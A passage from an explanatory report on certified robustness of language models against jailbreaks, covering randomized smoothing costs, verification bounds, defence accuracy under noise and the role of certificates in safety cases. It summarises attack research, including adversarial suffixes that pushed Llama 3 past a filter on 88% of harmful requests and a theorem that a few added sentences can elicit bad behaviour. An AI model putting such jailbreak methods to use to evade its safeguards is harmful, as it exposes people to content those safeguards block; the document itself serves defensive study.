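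The result depends on whether a real model contains a sufficiently distinct bad part. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract one, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly as a stand-in. They then gave the original model sentences that the copy had written. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicts, although it still tried to avoid the bad behaviour in some answers. The test concerned agreeableness, so it provides only indirect evidence about dangerous requests.

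They infer that limiting prompt length might protect a well-trained model. But the formula only gives a length at which an attack certainly exists. Showing that shorter prompts are safe would require a lower bound on the length of successful attacks.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the text certificates described earlier, because the attacker adds several sentences, or dozens of tokens, while those certificates typically cover changes to only a few tokens. The theorem also applies to the model alone, without a filter. It still holds if the system samples n answers and returns the best-behaved one, but the attacker then needs another (ln n)/β sentences.

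### Checking every possible string

A verifier that can only query a model cannot feasibly guarantee harmlessness on every prompt up to some length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the verifier skips even one prompt, the model could be harmful on that prompt and harmless on all the others. In the worst case, a sound verifier therefore has to try a number of prompts proportional to the total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

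This bound assumes that the verifier has no information about the model's structure and that the set of prompts has no structure to exploit. Bound propagation avoids the first assumption by using the model's weights. A developer can avoid the second by restricting the input. If an application accepts only questions built from one of 100 verbs and one of 100 nouns, there are 10,000 prompts, and the developer can run them all. This check is complete if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the judge labels every answer correctly. Agarwal and colleagues themselves propose approximating a transformer by a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine for which verification methods exist, but their construction starts from a transformer with a single layer.

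Randomized smoothing also only queries the model, but the bound doesn't apply to it because it certifies the smoothed model and accepts a small probability of error. If the base model fails on one isolated picture, a verifier that checks pictures one by one would miss the failure, but that picture has practically no effect on the smoothed model's vote.

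## What would a certified system cost to run, and would it stay useful?

A smoothed model runs its base model on many noisy copies of each input and combines the outputs by vote, whereas an ordinary chatbot runs once per question. The table compares published certificates by the number of runs they need per input.

| Certificate | Noisy copies per input | Time per input | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
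| Seferis and colleagues, judged answers | up to 50 | 1.6 s | four A100 GPUs |
| The same | 100 | 2.8 s | four A100 GPUs |
| The same | 1,000 | 38 s | four A100 GPUs |
| Delattre and colleagues, picture only | 10,000 | 156 s | one H100 GPU |
| The same, text and picture | 10,000 | 500 s | one H100 GPU |
| The same, reduced version | 10,000 | 44 s | one H100 GPU |
| Chen and colleagues, text only | 1,000,000 | not given | eight H800 GPUs |

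The compute needed for each copy depends on the method. Seferis and colleagues need a complete answer and a judge's label for each copy, while the filter of Delattre and colleagues outputs a single word. Erase-and-check, which doesn't use random noise, needs only 21 filter calls to cover a suffix of up to 20 tokens.

The system of Seferis and colleagues can process up to about 50 copies in roughly the time it takes to produce one answer, because the GPUs run the copies in parallel. The provider still pays to compute 50 answers for each one it sends. Seferis and colleagues caution that the time saving may disappear in production, where providers already fill their GPUs with other users' questions. A unanimous vote of 50 certifies a radius of at most 0.57 at σ = 0.5.

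The joint certificate takes longest because Delattre and colleagues compute a picture radius for several suffix lengths. More efficient processing cuts the time by about 30% without changing the result. The reduced version makes a single estimate for suffixes of up to eight tokens. This lowers the average picture radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average suffix length from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens. Running the filter takes nearly all the time, since the certificate's calculations take less than a second.

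If a service received a million image-text pairs a day and spent 156 seconds on each, it would need about 1,800 H100s running continuously. Running the filter once per pair at the same speed would take less than a fifth of one H100's time.

### Proving once and voting every time

A developer can compute certificates for a set of test inputs once, before release. At 500 seconds each, Delattre and colleagues' 400 meme pairs would take about 56 hours on one H100, which any large developer could afford. Chen and colleagues' full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight GPUs, but they probably used more copies than they needed. Using 100,000 copies instead of a million would have left their average radii at 1.64 tokens for masking and 1.63 for random replacement. Using 10,000 would have reduced the averages to 1.39 and 1.37. Text radii are whole numbers of tokens, so a slightly less precise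 estimate often gives the same radius.

The guarantee holds only if the deployed system adds noise to every input and takes a vote over the noisy copies. The number of copies it needs depends on the certified threshold, which is the minimum share of the vote that the right label keeps. If that threshold is 60%, a vote over about 65 copies returns the right label at least 95% of the time.

The filters of Chen and colleagues and of Delattre and colleagues instead flag an input if more than about one in 22,000 copies looks unsafe. If an attack has pushed an input exactly to that threshold, the number of copies needed for a 95% chance of even one unsafe label is

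$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-4.6\times 10^{-5})}\approx 65{,}000.$$

At the speed of the picture-only certificate, that takes about 17 minutes on an H100.

The system could stop at the first unsafe label, which would make obvious cases quick. If half of an input's copies look unsafe, the system would check only two on average. A harmless input usually produces no unsafe label, so the system has to check all 65,000 copies before letting it through. Ordinary users would therefore account for most of the running cost and wait the longest.

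A system that stops at the first unsafe label would also raise false alarms. Suppose one in 100,000 noisy copies of a harmless picture is labelled unsafe. That rate is below the threshold, so an exact smoothed filter would pass the picture, but this system would block it about 48% of the time.

An operator could use only 1,000 copies, which take about 16 seconds. The system would then catch an attacked input 95% of the time only if at least 0.3% of its copies look unsafe, so the certificate would have to use 0.3% as its threshold. At σ = 1, this threshold shortens every picture radius by 1.16. At β = 0.25, no certificate could cover more than four suffix tokens.

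### What noise does to ordinary use

Delattre and colleagues measured how accurate their filter remains after smoothing. The table gives accuracy in percent for different amounts of text noise β.

| Where the text noise falls | Picture noise σ | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0 | 100 | 75.7 | 32.4 | 3.8 |
| Whole text | 1 | 88.6 | 68.1 | 32.9 | 2.4 |
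| Suffix only | 0 | 100 | 100 | 94.9 | 88.8 |
| Suffix only | 1 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 85.0 |

Picture noise only does limited damage to the filter's accuracy, partly because a denoiser cleans each copy before it reaches the filter. Text noise over the whole prompt ruins accuracy, since replacing a quarter of the words in a short sentence often destroys its meaning. The unsmoothed filter scores 100%, so the test inputs were evidently ones it already classified correctly. The figures don't separate missed attacks from false alarms. Small differences between scores are unreliable, because the two rows with σ = 1 should agree at β = 0 but differ by three points.

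The good results for suffix noise depend on knowing where the suffix starts. Chen and colleagues point out that a defender doesn't know this, which is why they add noise to everything after the first ten tokens. On a real prompt, the noise would probably fall on some of the user's own words, and accuracy would then be between the suffix rows and the whole-text rows.

Picture noise matters more if the model has to answer questions about the noisy picture. At σ = 0.5, a detail that differs from its surroundings by a fifth of the brightness range has to cover about 19 pixels before its average colour stands out from the noise by three standard deviations. Small print and thin cracks would often disappear, and a denoiser can only estimate what was there. A smoothed filter avoids this problem because the operator can add noise only to the filter's copies and give the model the clear picture.

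### Using fewer model calls

*RRISE* reviews methods that save samples, some by stopping once the radius estimate is stable and others by using fewer samples for easy inputs. Early stopping requires a confidence limit that stays valid when it is checked repeatedly. The Clopper-Pearson limit assumes the number of samples is chosen in advance, so someone who checks it after every vote and stops at a favourable moment will issue too many false certificates. Seferis and colleagues note that a few samples can also reveal that a prompt will fail, so the remaining samples can be skipped. Delattre and colleagues leave early stopping to future work.

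Others reduce the computation needed for each certificate. Lin and colleagues report that their approximation cuts the computation per picture nearly tenfold, though it may overstate the vote share. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes a larger share of the tokens from longer texts, so the classifier reads shorter inputs. It needs less computation in total than two earlier methods, even though the radius is harder to calculate.

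Denoising text requires a capable second model. When Chen and colleagues used Vicuna or Llama 3 to restore the noisy prompts, the average certified radius was zero. Vicuna, for example, often repeated its instructions instead of repairing the text. A diffusion model for text gave a radius of 6.41 tokens against suffix attacks with random replacement. GPT-4o gave only 1.28 tokens, because it changed too many words and often turned harmful requests into harmless ones.

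The largest saving in compute comes from weakening the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most certificates with a test that runs the model on one noisy copy of the input. The input passes if the model's confidence exceeds a cut-off. To set the cut-off before deployment, the operator computes full certificates for 200 to 500 ordinary inputs, then picks a value that the model's confidence rarely exceeds on a noisy copy of an input without a certificate.

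The method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of future inputs will pass the test although an attack has changed their label. An attack of size r can also make an input more likely to pass, so during calibration the operator has to meet the stricter target

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With α at 5% and σ at 0.5, the target rate is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 0.08% at a radius of 0.75. Even 500 calibration inputs are too few to establish a rate below 0.2%, which would explain why the basic version approves nothing at a radius of 0.75.

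On ImageNet, the method approves 56% of pictures at a radius of 0.14, using 51 model calls per picture, 50 of them to choose the label. Ordinary smoothing certifies 70% with 2,000 calls per picture. At a radius of 0.5, the method approves 29% and ordinary smoothing certifies 55%. Running the full certificate whenever the quick test fails raises approval at the smaller radius to 72%, but takes 829 calls per picture on average. On a text classifier, the quick test approves 71% of inputs against one inserted token, compared with 89% for the full certificate. Against five inserted tokens, the rates fall to 4.5% and 15%.

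The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, so if the system approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong. The limit also assumes that the attacker starts from inputs like those in the calibration set, but a malicious user could start from others. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method to audit large datasets, monitor content or decide when to run the full certificate, all of which can tolerate occasional errors.

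Some networks need no votes because their design limits how much a small change in the input can change the output. The best such network that Zargarbashi and colleagues list certifies the correct label for 41.2% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for smoothing on a standard network. Nobody has built a competitive language model with a useful limit of this kind.

### The evidence developers give now

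Developers of leading models support their claims about jailbreaks with tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI bases its claim of greater robustness on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders. In addition to refusals, the company uses safety classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards.

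Anthropic says in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It gave the model's cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin and accepts that they block some harmless requests. Similarly, a smoothed filter with a low threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Test results depend heavily on the quality of the attack. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 3 behind a filter that rejects improbable text, and succeeded on 88% of harmful requests. In another version of the attack, the tokens used in the search did not always match those the model received, and the success rate fell to 9.3%. A developer who tested only with that version might have concluded that the defence worked.

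Randomised defences are even harder to test. A longer version of the same attack defeated nearly every defence without randomness, but Llama 3 still refused about 80% of requests when the system masked or replaced random tokens. Chen and colleagues believe the true robustness is much lower, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change what a request means, and the randomness mainly hinders the search for tokens that work. A certificate doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, but their certificates for a Llama 3 filter cover only about six replaced tokens on average in the suffix setting. Longer attacks, such as these 20-token suffixes, usually fall outside the guarantee, and the tests may overstate how well the defence resists them.

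People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. A certificate requires failure to be defined in advance, but people could still dispute a judge's labels.

### A certificate inside a safety case

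A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue either that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm, based on tests of dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards keep the risk low. A robustness certificate could support only the argument about safeguards.

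Suppose a platform wants to show that third parties cannot get a hateful meme past its filter by making invisible changes to the picture. A certificate proves that a meme the filter flags will stay flagged if the changes stay within the certified radius. The platform needs other evidence that the filter recognises hateful memes, that the deployed system uses the same noise as the certified one and enough votes, and that nobody can post a picture without going through the filter. It also has to show that every invisible change stays within the radius, but current radii are too small for that, so the platform could defend only a narrower claim about changes of one to three brightness levels.

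Malicious users are harder to cover. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models how a user's chance of causing harm grows over time and simulates the effect of a released jailbreak. The simulation assumes, for example, that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like one that never had them. A certificate for small changes does not rule out such a jailbreak. If 5% of successful attacks fell inside the certified set, the certificate would eliminate at most that 5%, and those attackers could switch to another method. The developer would still need red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to estimate how quickly people find jailbreaks outside the set. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend combining their certificates with red-teaming, monitoring, access controls and human oversight.

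Developers also have to update the safety case when the system changes. A new filter, a new denoiser or even a reworded safety policy creates a different base model, so they have to compute the certificates again. For a few hundred test inputs this is manageable, and it takes much less compute than voting on every query.
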